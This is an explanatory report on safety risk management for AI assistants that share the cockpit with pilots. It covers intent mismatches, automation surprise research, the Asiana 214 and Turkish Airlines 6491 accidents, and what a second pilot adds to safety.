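# Safety Risk Management for AI That Shares the Cockpit: Intent Mismatches and the Loss of the Second Pilot

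## Safety risk management, airline crews and collaborative automation

Aviation organisations use safety risk management (SRM) to decide whether an operation, or a change to one, is safe enough. A team describes the system, identifies its hazards, analyses and assesses the risk of each hazard, and controls the risks that are too high.

This process is hard to apply to an AI assistant that shares tasks with a pilot. Some assistants only offer information. Others are collaborative automation, which pursues a shared goal with the pilot and can take initiative, propose, negotiate and act. Such an assistant can work exactly as specified and still endanger the aircraft because the pilot expected it to do something else. In an airliner today, a second pilot may catch the misunderstanding, but industry and regulators are studying operations with only one pilot at the controls for part of the cruise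 or for the whole flight.

### The five steps

The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Safety Risk Management Policy* (2023) is the main American policy text on safety risk management (SRM). The FAA regulates US aviation and provides the country's air traffic control, and the policy binds its own offices. Airlines and manufacturers carry out their own SRM, and the FAA generally does not do it for them. The current edition, Order 8040.4C, is dated 29 September 2023 and took effect 18 months later.

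The team first describes the system by defining its boundaries, gathering incident data and earlier assessments, and modeling the operation in enough detail to see where hazards could arise. It also writes a risk acceptance plan, so that the criteria are set before the results are known. The plan names the criteria a risk must meet and the managers who will decide whether to accept it.

Next, the team identifies hazards, which are conditions that could lead to or contribute to an accident. The 2023 edition widened the FAA's definition to include lesser incidents. The FAA's list of places to look for hazards includes weather, equipment, the human-machine interface, operating procedures and organisational culture. The team records the possible effects of each hazard.

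To analyse the risk, the team estimates the severity of each effect and the likelihood of an effect of that severity. For likelihood, the FAA prefers analytical data, then empirical data, then expert judgment. The team records every assumption with its rationale and excludes effects with a probability below 1 × 10⁻¹¹.

In risk assessment, the team decides whether the risk estimated during analysis is acceptable. They plot each hazard on a risk matrix, a grid of severity against likelihood, and compare the result with the criteria in the acceptance plan.

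In the last step, control, the team designs safeguards, predicts the risk that would remain with them in place, and checks that they have not created new hazards or weakened older protections. If the remaining risk is too high, the team revises the design and repeats the analysis. A manager, rather than the team, is responsible for accepting the risk, and a planned change at the FAA cannot go ahead without the manager's signature.

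The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), describes an assistant that listens to air traffic control, picks out radio frequencies and suggests them to the pilot. The pilot checks each one before tuning the radio, but EASA notes a risk of complacency and over-reliance. A safety risk management (SRM) team might analyse the assistant as follows, though the details here are invented. The system includes the software, the pilot, the radio and the controller. One hazard is that the pilot accepts a wrong frequency because the last two hundred suggestions were right. The team estimates how often the software mishears, how often a pilot would miss the error, and what could happen while the aircraft is out of contact. If the risk is too high, the airline might require pilots to read the frequency back to the controller before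 they look at the screen. That adds work at busy moments, so the team has to analyse the new procedure too.

### What a manufacturer assesses

A manufacturer seeking certification of an aircraft design makes a narrower assessment. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, US rules require an aircraft system to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard. Engineers use industry standards to work out how critical each subsystem or algorithm is, which determines how rigorously it must be developed. The worse the outcome of a failure, the rarer the manufacturer must show the failure to be.

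Much of the difference from SRM is in what counts as the system. For airborne equipment, EASA cites ARP4761, an industry standard that defines a system as a combination of items arranged to perform a specific function. The FAA order's broader definition includes people, procedures, information and facilities as well as hardware and software.

Certification mainly examines the aircraft, but it also considers the pilots. Manufacturers must show that the minimum crew can handle the workload and reach the controls, and regulators have long experience of assessing how crews use automation. An airline's own SRM has to cover its training, its rosters, the habits its crews develop on night flights, and the period after approval. SRM starts again whenever service data reveal a new hazard or a safeguard that doesn't work.

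Suppose a manufacturer certifies an AI assistant on the assumption that two pilots will monitor it. An airline that later wanted only one pilot to monitor it would need a new analysis and a change in the law, even though the software had not changed.

### Two pilots, and proposals for fewer

An airline crew normally divides its work between a pilot flying and a pilot monitoring. The pilot flying controls the flight path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches the instruments and the other pilot's actions, and usually works the radio. The roles don't depend on rank, and a captain and first officer commonly swap them from one flight to the next, though the captain always stays in command. Much of the arrangement's value comes from the cross-check, in which one person or system examines another's decision or action.

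European law requires a second pilot for most commercial flying. According to EASA's page on its rulemaking task on reduced crews, commercial air transport needs two pilots at the controls in every turbojet aeroplane and every aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. A single pilot may fly commercially at night or under instrument flight rules only in a turboprop with nine passenger seats or fewer.

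Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, a study for EASA by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, list three small jets approved for one pilot: the Cessna Citation 525, the Pilatus PC-24 and the Honda HA-420. The approval has conditions. The Honda, for instance, needs a working autopilot and its quick reference handbooks on board. The approval covers only the aircraft, and the two-pilot rule governs the commercial operation, so a European charter company carrying paying passengers in the same jet still needs two pilots. Rutten and colleagues give the number of people at risk as a main reason for the rule, since a large airliner can carry ten to a hundred times as many passengers as a small aeroplane.

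Two proposals would relax the requirement for two pilots in the cockpit. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), two pilots are aboard, but one flies alone during parts of the cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), one pilot is in the cockpit from take-off to landing. EASA treats SiPO as the later stage and holds both proposals to an equivalent level of safety, meaning each must be at least as safe as the two-pilot operation it replaces. Help from the ground and a more capable cockpit would have to make up for the missing pilot. EASA's research project concluded that, with current cockpits, an equivalent level of safety cannot be sufficiently demonstrated even for eMCO.

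### EASA's levels of AI

More capable cockpits include assistants. EASA's concept paper sorts these into three levels, each with two parts, based on how the human and the machine divide decisions, actions and authority.

| Level | EASA's name | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | The assistant helps the pilot take in information. The pilot decides and acts. |
| 1B | Cognitive assistance in decision and action selection | The assistant suggests. The pilot decides and acts. |
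| 2A | Cooperation | The assistant carries out predefined tasks toward the pilot's own goal. The pilot oversees and can override. |
| 2B | Collaboration | Pilot and assistant work toward a shared goal and can redistribute tasks in real time. The pilot oversees and can override. |
| 3A | Advanced automation, with a human safeguard | The assistant decides and acts. A human monitors remotely. |
| 3B | Advanced automation, without supervision | The assistant decides and acts with no human involvement. |

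The system moves from giving advice at Level 1 to taking action at Level 2, and gains full authority at Level 3. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0, for software that gathers and analyses information but has no direct user and no link to a decision.

How much a system does is a poor guide to its level. The radio assistant above is at 1B, and an experimental auto-taxi system from Boeing is only at 2A, although it drives an airliner around an airport. The Boeing system listens to the controller's taxi clearance, plans a route and shows it to the crew for confirmation. It then works the thrust, brakes and nosewheel, stopping for obstacles or steering around them. This counts as cooperation because the goal is the crew's and the division of labour is fixed in advance.

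The difference between 2A and 2B is easiest to see in a single task, such as the descent EASA uses as an example. The pilot and the assistant share the goal of managing the flight profile. The assistant controls speed with the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot controls attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone. EASA presents this as collaboration, but it is easy to imagine the task as either 2A or 2B.

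In cooperation, for example, the pilot selects a speed and the assistant holds it. If the controller then asks for a lower altitude sooner than planned, the pilot works out a steeper descent and selects a new speed, which the assistant also holds. The assistant reports what it is doing and takes on no other tasks.

In collaboration, the assistant shares the pilot's goal of reaching the new altitude in time. It calculates that the aircraft will arrive too high, proposes a faster descent, and offers to take over the pitch as well while the pilot talks to the controller. The pilot may accept, refuse or suggest an alternative. A few minutes later, the division of work may have changed again.

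EASA uses the term *allocation scheme* for the full set of tasks that the pilot or the assistant could ever hold, which is fixed at both 2A and 2B. The *allocation pattern* is who holds which task at a given moment. The pattern is predefined at 2A and dynamic at 2B, where the pilot and the assistant may still never hold the same task at the same time. A pilot can learn the 2A pattern in training but has to keep track of the 2B pattern in flight.

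Regulators disagree about how far to describe AI as a teammate. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024), a paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, describes a 2B system as an agent that works with human colleagues and can negotiate with them. The FAA rejects this language in its roadmap, which states that "AI cannot be a copilot" and that safety depends on pilots understanding that they cannot reason or negotiate with such a system as they would with another person. The disagreement is partly about wording. EASA grants that an AI system has only a "situation representation" and no awareness, and at Level 2 it keeps the human accountable. But the FAA has a practical point, because software does not operate or malfunction as a person does. A pilot who expects an assistant to act as a colleague would will sometimes predict its behaviour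 wrongly.

### Assistants and crews in late 2026

The collaborative assistants shown publicly so far are research systems and demonstrations. Boeing presented its auto-taxi work at EASA's AI conference in August 2025, which also featured two digital-assistant projects, JARVIS from Collins and DARWIN from Honeywell (EASA, 2025). The EU-funded HAIKU project has studied two cockpit assistants. One, at Level 1B, directs a startled single pilot to the instruments that matter, and the other, at Level 2B, works out a new destination with the crew when weather or a closure rules out the planned airport. The finalists in an EASA competition in September 2026 included FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit aid that helps crews compare options. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) quotes its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, as saying that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". That would make FOR-DEC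 AI a Level 1 system.

EASA proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025 but had not yet responded to public comments by the following September, and its Level 3 guidance was still a draft. Crews have changed less than cockpits, and the two-pilot rule remains in force. EASA now plans to develop and evaluate advanced cockpit technology in two-pilot operations before it considers smaller crews. Two pilots will therefore probably monitor the next AI assistants to reach European airliners.

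### When every part works

In conventional hazard analysis, an engineer supposes that a component stops or gives a wrong output, then traces the effects on the aircraft. This method has served aviation well, and an AI assistant needs it as much as any other equipment does, because sensors fail and software has bugs.

In a hypothetical example of the collaborative descent, the assistant is holding the speed with throttle and airbrakes when the controller suddenly tells the pilot to climb because of other traffic. The pilot raises the nose and pushes the throttles forward. The designers have specified that a pilot who moves a control takes over that control, so the pilot immediately gains the throttles but the assistant keeps the airbrakes. The assistant is still set to hold the speed, so it extends the airbrakes as thrust increases. The aircraft then climbs poorly when it most needs to climb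 to avoid the other traffic.

The problem is an intent mismatch, a difference between the assistant's intent and what the pilot expects it to do. ("Intent" here means only the goal an assistant is working toward and the actions it will take next, and implies no mental state.) No part failed: the engines delivered the thrust, the airbrakes moved on command, and the software followed its specification. The pilot reasonably assumed that taking the throttles meant taking control of the speed. An engineer could consider how each part might fail without finding the mismatch.

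In principle, SRM can cover intent mismatches, since they are conditions that could contribute to an accident and the FAA already tells its teams to look at the human-machine interface and at procedures. But the order describes the next step, risk analysis, as a study of what makes "errors or failures" more or less likely. This description is difficult to apply because a mismatch need not involve a failure, and calling it pilot error would blame the pilot for a rule that the designers chose.

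The problem is also not unique to AI. The airbrake case could arise with ordinary software, and the FAA wants questions about how people and automation fit together treated as human factors questions unless AI adds a risk that other automation lacks. A 2B assistant creates more opportunities for the problem to arise because it has more goals of its own and more ways to pursue them, and because the division of work can change several times in one descent.

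In a two-pilot crew, the pilot monitoring might see the airbrakes extend and say so. With only one pilot aboard, the person best placed to notice already believes that the assistant is no longer controlling the speed.

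## How an assistant's intent and a pilot's expectation come apart

A pilot has to infer what an assistant will do next from the displays, the movement of the aircraft and experience of earlier flights, and usually infers correctly. An intent mismatch begins when the inference is wrong, or when something changes and a correct inference becomes outdated. The mismatch can last a long time because a pilot who believes the inference is correct has little reason to check it again.

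### From cue to assumption

Suppose an assistant plans routes around storms and, once the pilot agrees, flies them through the autopilot. The pilot accepts a route that passes north of a storm. The new route appears on the map, the autopilot display shows that it is active, and the aircraft turns north. From these cues the pilot infers that the assistant is taking the aircraft around the northern side, and expects it to hold this heading for about ten minutes and then turn back toward the original route. The pilot moves on to the radio and the fuel figures, glancing at the map now and then to check that nothing looks wrong.

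Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed four experienced pilots for *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*. One described checking that the hydraulic pressure was in the green range without caring whether it was 260 or 280 bar. This is sensible, because nobody could fly an airliner while interpreting every number afresh. But a pilot who works this way notices mainly what the display marks as abnormal. If new weather data lead the assistant to switch to a southern route, every gauge stays green and the pilot may not notice the change.

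According to *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017), such errors tend to arise when the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, the user's mental model of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do. A collaborative assistant meets the first condition by design, since it is supposed to take the initiative. Designers and trainers can still improve the pilot's mental model and the assistant's feedback.

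The feedback can be weak even when the aircraft is in serious trouble. *Final Report Safety Assessment 2030* (Meyer, Bjursten Carlsson and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Swedish air traffic provider LFV and the manufacturer Saab, summarises Sherry and Mauro's analysis of 19 loss-of-control accidents. In those accidents, the cockpit did not give the crew the cues they needed to intervene, partly because the automation had responded to a rare failure silently or in a way that masked it.

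### The mismatch comes before the surprise

An automation surprise is the moment an operator discovers that automation is not behaving as expected. The mismatch starts earlier. In the airbrake example, it starts when the pilot pushes the throttles forward and the assistant keeps the airbrakes extended, but the surprise comes when the pilot wonders why the aircraft is climbing so badly. Some mismatches never produce a surprise, because the assistant's action happens to suit the pilot or the aircraft crashes before the pilot notices.

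Meyer and colleagues give an example from air traffic control in which the gap lasted for hours. After Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared from controllers' screens in March 2014, the airline's operations centre believed that its flight tracker was exchanging signals with the aircraft, and controllers heard that MH370 was still flying. The tracker was working normally throughout, but it was only projecting the aircraft's expected position. The operations centre corrected the mistake more than two hours after the aircraft's transponder stopped transmitting.

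A pilot who discovers a mismatch late has less time to respond, and surprise uses up some of that time. Dehais and Peysakhovich tracked pilots' eyes in a simulator while the autopilot did something unexpected, in a study that Meyer and colleagues also review. The pilots could fix the problem by turning one knob to reduce the selected speed, but most did not do so at once. They looked around the cockpit more than before while spending less time on each instrument, and many kept disconnecting and reconnecting the autopilot.

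### Sources of mismatch

The cockpit cases that follow are invented, as are their numbers, and most of them use the storm-routing assistant.

Suppose the destination closes and the assistant ranks three other airports, all of which meet the safety minimums. It puts one first because most of the passengers could catch a connection there, but the pilot assumes that airport is the safest. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) describes a rerouting prototype from the HAIKU project that could invite the same misreading, since it weighs passenger connections along with fuel and runway length. Flight computers have long created similar conflicts by trading fuel against time, but the crew can look up the setting that controls the trade. A learned system can pick up priorities from its training data that nobody wrote down, so the manual can't list them.

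The assistant and the pilot may also share a goal but have different data. For example, the assistant plans a route through a gap between two storms using a twelve-minute-old weather picture. The pilot's radar shows the gap closing, and the pilot assumes the assistant has the same information. Automation has always depended on its sensors, but an AI assistant may combine many more sources and present the result as a single line on a map, so the pilot can't tell how old each input was.

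Natural-language instructions bring a newer problem, because the assistant can misjudge how broadly they apply. A pilot might say "keep us clear of that weather", meaning the storm ahead. The assistant could apply the instruction to the rest of the flight and, an hour later, turn away from a harmless shower near the destination. It could also read such an instruction too narrowly, avoiding one storm and flying into the next. A pilot can enter the wrong number on a conventional autopilot, but the number has a fixed meaning. *Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Single Pilot Operations Era* (Pechlivanis, Ziakkas and colleagues, 2026) lists ambiguity as a risk of natural-language interfaces. It reports earlier tests in which structured requests, which spelled out the intent, constraints and context, had a mean task-success score of 4.6, against 2.8 for unstructured ones. That is a large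 gain, but it depends on the pilot phrasing requests carefully during an emergency.

Confusion over who has authority can do as much harm as a misunderstood request. For example, an assistant might propose a new route and fly it unless the pilot refuses within 30 seconds, while the pilot, who is talking to a controller, believes that nothing will happen without approval. HAIKU's assistant for control towers can already take certain actions unless the controller stops it. Pilots have misjudged who controls what since the first autopilots. The problem grows at EASA's Level 2B, where the rule for who decides may change from one task to the next.

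Unannounced mode changes are probably the best-known source of such mismatches. In Miami in 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 became absorbed in what looked like a landing-gear fault. A light force on the control wheel disengaged the altitude hold, and the crew did not hear the altitude alert before the aircraft crashed, according to a list of automation accidents published by MITRE. A conventional autopilot has a limited set of named modes that pilots can memorise, but the storm-routing assistant could stay in one mode and change its plan every time new weather data arrived. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, call a system unstable if a small change in its input can greatly change its output. Their example is an air traffic tool whose recommended landing sequence keeps changing.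 A pilot who looked away from such a system for a minute could have an outdated idea of its plan without having missed any announcement.

Sometimes the pilot is right about the action but wrong about its timing. For example, a pilot accepts a turn, expects it immediately and asks the cabin crew to sit down. The assistant waits for a waypoint 40 miles ahead, and by then the crew have stood up again. Older flight computers also do this when they carry out something a pilot programmed long before. The difference in pace between pilot and assistant is new. Larwood and colleagues describe the human and the machine as running separate cycles of observing, deciding and acting, possibly at very different rates. An assistant could revise its plan several times while a pilot was still considering the first version.

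Finally, the assistant's behaviour may change while the pilot's expectations stay the same. After an overnight update, for example, the assistant might begin turning away from storms 20 miles earlier than it did the day before. Conventional software can also surprise pilots with functions they have never heard of, as it did on the Boeing 737 MAX, but its engineers can list what they changed. Retraining a learned system can shift its behaviour in situations where nobody intended a change. Unfamiliar conditions can also change how the assistant behaves, even without an update. Larwood and colleagues advise analysts to ask whether performance declines gracefully near the edge of the conditions the system was designed for, and whether the same input always produces the same output. Generative AI often produces different outputs from the same input because its designers build in some randomness.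 A pilot who learned how the assistant behaves on summer routes in Europe may therefore know less than they think about how it will behave in a monsoon.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco in clear weather, and three passengers died. The crew had expected the autothrottle, which adjusts the engines to hold a selected speed, to keep the aircraft at 137 knots, but it was not controlling the speed.

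The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) traces the misunderstanding to a few actions on the approach. The aircraft was too high, so the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called flight level change to descend faster. But the altitude set on the panel was above the aircraft, so the system began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode that leaves the thrust levers where the pilot has set them. The pilot then lowered the nose, and the aircraft descended with its engines at idle.

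Roger Cox, who led the operational side of the investigation, writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that all three pilots in the cockpit told investigators the autothrottle should have engaged by itself and maintained the speed. The 777 has a feature that normally engages the autothrottle if the speed stays about 8 knots too low for one second, but it does not work in HOLD. Paradoxically, it would have worked if the autothrottle had been fully disconnected, according to an article from Informa Markets. The pilot flying later told investigators of being "astonished" that the speed had not held, FlightGlobal reported.

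The most direct cue was the word HOLD, shown in green on a display in front of each pilot, but none of them noticed it. The pilot flying had not called out the switch to flight level change mode, and the pilot monitoring was probably busy with the flaps. Even a pilot who saw the word would have needed to know that HOLD mode disabled the low-speed protection. Boeing's manual was unclear about this, and the training slides left it out. One instructor had encountered the problem in flight and taught it to his students, including the pilot flying, who evidently did not retain the lesson.

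The pilots had other cues they could read without knowing how the autothrottle worked. The thrust levers stayed at idle for 70 seconds while the speed fell from 169 to 109 knots. At 500 feet the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the correct path. Lights beside the runway then showed that it was too low. No one advanced the throttles until 28 seconds after the speed dropped below 137 knots. The pilot monitoring called "speed" at 90 feet, according to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, slides from its hearing on the accident. By then the aircraft could no longer climb away.

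The crew also came close to correcting the problem by accident. Asiana pilots had an informal habit of switching off both flight directors, which show the pilot how to steer, and then switching one back on. If both had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have returned to holding 137 knots, but at least one was always on, so the autothrottle stayed in HOLD.

The NTSB named the crew's handling of the descent and their poor monitoring of the speed as the probable cause. It listed the automation's complexity, and its inadequate description in manuals and training, as contributing factors. A hazard analyst might give more weight to those contributing factors. Cox found that many other 777 pilots did not know the autothrottle could become dormant. When many trained pilots share a false belief about a system, the mismatch is foreseeable, and an assessment could have found it before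 the accident.

### Turkish Airlines 6491

The second accident began with a false signal on 16 January 2017, as a Boeing 747 freighter approached Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan, at night in freezing fog. The aircraft, operated by ACT Airlines as Turkish Airlines flight 6491, flew over the whole runway and hit the ground 900 metres beyond the far end. The four crew members and 35 people on the ground died, according to the Interstate Aviation Committee's *Final Report on Results of the Air Accident Investigation*, completed in February 2020.

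An airliner landing in fog follows a radio beam called a glideslope, which normally marks a descent of about three degrees to the runway. The same equipment can produce false glideslopes at steeper angles above the real one, and an aircraft that descends too late may meet a false one first. The 747 descended too late, and FlightGlobal reports that its autopilot captured a false glideslope and then took the aircraft down a path that overshot the airport.

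None of the crew survived to say what they had expected. They seem to have known that the aircraft was too high, but they continued the approach as if the autopilot would still bring them to the runway. The autopilot kept descending as programmed and, after the aircraft had passed the runway, entered its flare mode, which raises the nose for touchdown. The crew were supposed to abandon the landing at 100 feet if they could not see the runway. They pressed the go-around button at 58 feet, and the aircraft hit the ground three seconds later, according to Aviation Week's *Turkish Crew Starts Descent Too Late, Leading To Crash In Kyrgyzstan*.

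Comparing the aircraft's height with its distance from the runway could have revealed the gap. On a three-degree path, an aircraft loses about 320 feet per nautical mile, so it should be roughly 1,600 feet above the runway when it is five miles away. A pilot who made that comparison would have seen that the aircraft was far too high, whatever the autopilot display showed.

AeroInside's *MyCargo B744 at Bishkek on Jan 16th 2017, impacted terrain* (2020) reports that the investigators blamed the crew for failing to monitor the aircraft's position relative to the glideslope and for not going around in time. Meyer and colleagues call the accident an automation surprise and say the system was too complex for the pilots to interpret its indications. The two explanations are compatible, and the investigators also advised Boeing to consider changing the autopilot's logic so that it could not automatically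 follow a path that did not lead to the runway.

### How often automation surprises pilots

Accidents show how bad a mismatch can be, but they are poor evidence of how common mismatches are. *Automation surprise* (De Boer and Hurts, 2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three automation surprises a year. Fewer than 10% of the cases put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as the wrong speed or altitude. The paper estimated that a pilot would have a surprise serious enough to report once every one to three years. Surprises were more common among less experienced pilots, in more complex autopilot modes and on duty periods of more than eight hours.

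De Boer and Dekker used the same survey to compare two explanations. The first is that pilots trust the automation too much and stop paying attention. The second is that pilots are trying to make sense of a complex system but lack the knowledge to predict it. The first explanation points toward training pilots to be more vigilant, and the second toward simplifying the system.

De Boer and Dekker favour the second account. The overtrust account predicts that trust would fall after a surprise, but 59% of pilots reported no loss of trust in the automation after their latest one. Most pilots (89%) said they had noticed the surprise themselves, while 7% learned of it from an alert and 5% from the other pilot.

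Those results are weaker than they look because pilots answering the questionnaire had to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", which favours surprises they discovered themselves. They also could not report a mismatch that nobody noticed. The 5% figure therefore does not measure how much a second pilot contributes.

The pilots' answers about causes are also hard to interpret. They cited a system malfunction in 63% of the 180 surprises. De Boer and Dekker think that most of these systems were working as designed and that the pilots had misunderstood them, since certified aircraft equipment rarely fails. This is plausible, and would make intent mismatches very common among the surprises, but nobody checked the individual cases. The paper also seems to understate overtrust. Pilots cited too much trust in 38 cases, which the paper reports as 12% of the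 315 reasons they gave. Those cases make up 21% of the 180 surprises, which is the base the paper uses for malfunctions.

Meyer and colleagues adapted the questionnaire for 48 Swedish air traffic controllers, whose software mostly supplies information and does not act on its own. The controllers cited system malfunction most often (42%), followed by lack of system knowledge and unclear displays (23% each). They rarely cited fatigue, which was a factor for pilots. None of the surprises brought aircraft too close together. The team later developed a workshop method for predicting such surprises.

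In a later presentation, *Automation Surprise in Air Traffic Control*, Meyer, Fritz and colleagues (2025) put the controllers' rate at 0.6 surprises per shift, far above the pilots' rate. The controllers' surprises were milder, however, and included moments of curiosity or slight irritation. Many involved a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft. One controller complained that "it didn't indicate a conflict, then suddenly it did", after which the warning disappeared again. Only 4% of controllers associated their surprise with some risk of aircraft losing separation. Meyer and colleagues suggest that surprises in the cockpit are more critical because the automation has already acted, which leaves less time to recover. Even so, the Swedish results show that a system that only gives advice can still surprise people often, which is a concern for EASA's Level 1 assistants.

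### Whether explanations help

If mismatches happen because pilots misunderstand what the automation is doing, an assistant that explains itself might reduce them. Pechlivanis and colleagues call explainable AI a prerequisite for single-pilot operations. They argue that a pilot must be able to question a recommendation, understand its assumptions and anticipate how the system will behave when conditions get worse. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* adds that pilots could not follow the reasoning of some AI systems without an explanation, however much classroom training they had.

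The pilots who spoke to Zhang and colleagues wanted explanations most when the assistant's advice differed from their own view. An explanation could help in such cases, because a pilot who learned that the assistant had ranked an airport first for its passenger connections could ask for a different ranking.

But the direct evidence is limited. Zhang and colleagues interviewed only four pilots, three of them test pilots, and asked for their opinions without testing a system. The tests that Pechlivanis and colleagues report compared ways of phrasing a request. They did not compare an assistant that explained itself with one that didn't, so the better scores can't be attributed to explanations.

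Explanations could also make things worse. The pilots in Zhang's study worried about automation that helps when they have little to do and adds work when they are busy. An explanation that arrives during a difficult approach could add work in this way. Larwood and colleagues give the example of an AI tool that recommends landing sequences to a controller. If the controller needs too long to understand a recommendation, the tool loses its benefit. After a few such delays, the controller may start to ignore the tool or accept its recommendations without understanding them. The researchers analysed what could go wrong but did not measure how often it does.

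A more basic limit of explanations is that a pilot has to know when to ask for one. The Asiana crew did not look at the accurate indication of the autothrottle's mode in front of them because they believed they already knew what the autothrottle was doing. They might have missed a longer message in the same place too. An assistant could explain without being asked, but it would need a way to tell when the pilot was mistaken, or it would have to explain everything and add to the pilot's workload.

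An explanation can also describe correctly what the system is doing but be wrong about the aircraft's actual situation. If the autopilot at Bishkek had displayed "Descending on the glideslope to runway 26", the message would have matched the signal the autopilot had captured and would probably have reassured the crew. The crew could have detected the error from the aircraft's height and distance from the runway, which did not depend on that signal.

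## What the second pilot contributes and what is lost without one

Before an airline can replace the second pilot, someone has to work out what that pilot does. The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre and its German counterpart, DLR, tried to do so in a study for EASA. Roelen (2023) described the method in *Report on Baseline Risk Framework for eMCOs*. It starts with an event that could disturb a cruise flight, such as a fuel leak or a storm on the route, and traces the steps by which the event could end well or badly. For each step, Roelen listed the tasks of a normal crew alongside those of a lone pilot, a resting pilot and the aircraft itself.

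Roelen planned to assign a probability to every step. Two years later, in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) instead assessed about 25 scenarios qualitatively. They could not estimate how much several systems meant to support a lone pilot would help, because manufacturers had not given them details of those systems.

### The second pilot's jobs

The table lists six jobs that a second pilot does for safety. The verdicts in the last column are based partly on the study's findings from mid-2025.

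| Job | Example | Can a machine do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Catching slips | Noticing that a colleague is about to shut down the wrong engine | Only for some predictable tasks |
| Challenging decisions | Asking why the flight should divert to this airport and not a nearer one | Not with proven reliability |
| Sharing the workload | Talking to the controller while the other pilot flies | Partly |
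| Detecting incapacitation | Noticing that a colleague has stopped making sense | Not as well as a pilot |
| Taking over | Landing after a colleague faints | Partly: autopilots can hold a cruise, and some small aircraft can land themselves |
| Calming a startled colleague | Saying what the instruments show after a loud bang | No proven replacement |

Slips are probably the easiest errors for software to catch. If a controller sends a new altitude by datalink, software can compare it with the altitude the pilot selects, because the system already has the correct value. But Rutten and colleagues concluded that a lone pilot would need a new system or procedure to replace the cross-check in ten scenarios, from an unexpected change of airspeed to an engine failure. They found no single replacement that would work for every task. One of the hardest errors to catch is a wrong position caused by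 GPS spoofing, in which someone transmits false satellite signals. No alert sounds and the position looks plausible, so detection depends on the pilot's training, experience and alertness.

Decisions are harder to check than slips because there may be no known right answer to compare them with. In one of the study's simulator sessions, a lone pilot handling a medical emergency in the cabin chose the wrong diversion airport. The mistake went uncorrected until the resting pilot came back and the two worked through FORDEC, a decision-making method whose steps are facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. One case is not enough to tell how often lone pilots choose badly, and a good AI model might also have spotted the error. But to demonstrate an equivalent level of safety, a manufacturer would have to show that its system catches at least as many bad decisions as a first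 officer does, and Rutten and colleagues don't report how many a first officer catches.

A lone pilot has to fly, navigate and communicate, which looks manageable in a quiet cruise because the autopilot does most of the flying. Under eMCO, the lone pilot is supposed to wake the other one when things get busy. But people can stay groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, and during that time the second pilot should not fly or take part in decisions. Waking the second pilot therefore adds work at first, because the lone pilot has to handle the problem in the meantime and then explain it to a colleague who slept through the beginning.

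The study is least helpful on startle. Airlines teach crew resource management, the skill of using everyone available to handle a problem, but a lone pilot has no colleague in the cockpit to help them recover from a surprise. Rutten and colleagues expect that lone pilots will need different procedures for this, but they don't describe any. The HAIKU assistant that directs a startled pilot to the right instruments is an attempt to fill this gap. But a pilot who has just been surprised by the storm-routing assistant turning the wrong way may not want another assistant's advice on what to look at next.

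### Why two checkers may not be redundant

If two pilots working alone would each miss 1% of errors, and their misses are unrelated, only one error in 10,000 gets past both. But pilots in the same cockpit read the same displays, learned from the same manuals and are often equally tired, so they are likely to miss some of the same errors.

All three pilots in the Asiana cockpit had the same false belief about the autothrottle. *In-Flight Medical Incapacitation and Impairment of U.S. Airline Pilots* (DeJohn, Wolbrink and Larcher, 2004) describes the crash of a cargo DC-8 in which fatigue had impaired both the captain and the first officer. The captain had been awake for 40 of the previous 66 hours and the first officer for 47. The aircraft crashed after the captain stalled it in a turn on the approach.

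Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann developed the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) for nuclear power plants. It can be used to estimate the chance that a checker misses an error the first person has already missed. An analyst first estimates *p*, the chance that the checker would miss the error when working independently. The analyst then judges how strongly the checker depends on the first person and adjusts *p* with the formula for that level of dependence.

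| Dependence | Chance that the checker also misses the error | If *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | *p* | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*) / 20 | about 6% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*) / 7 | about 15% |
| High | (1 + *p*) / 2 | about 50% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

In these formulas, low dependence means that the checker repeats the first person's mistake one time in 20 and checks as well as usual the other 19 times. The checker repeats the mistake one time in seven with moderate dependence and one time in two with high dependence. Swain and Guttmann chose these fractions by judgment, so the results are rough.

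Even so, the formulas show why a better checker may not help much. With moderate dependence, cutting *p* from 1% to 0.1% lowers the conditional miss rate only from 15.1% to 14.4%. Reducing the dependence from moderate to low while keeping *p* at 1% lowers the rate to about 6%. In a cockpit, the pilot monitoring could reduce dependence by working out the expected height from the distance to the runway before looking at what the autopilot is doing. A captain who asks "That looks fine, doesn't it?" increases the dependence.

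### An assistant that checks its own plan

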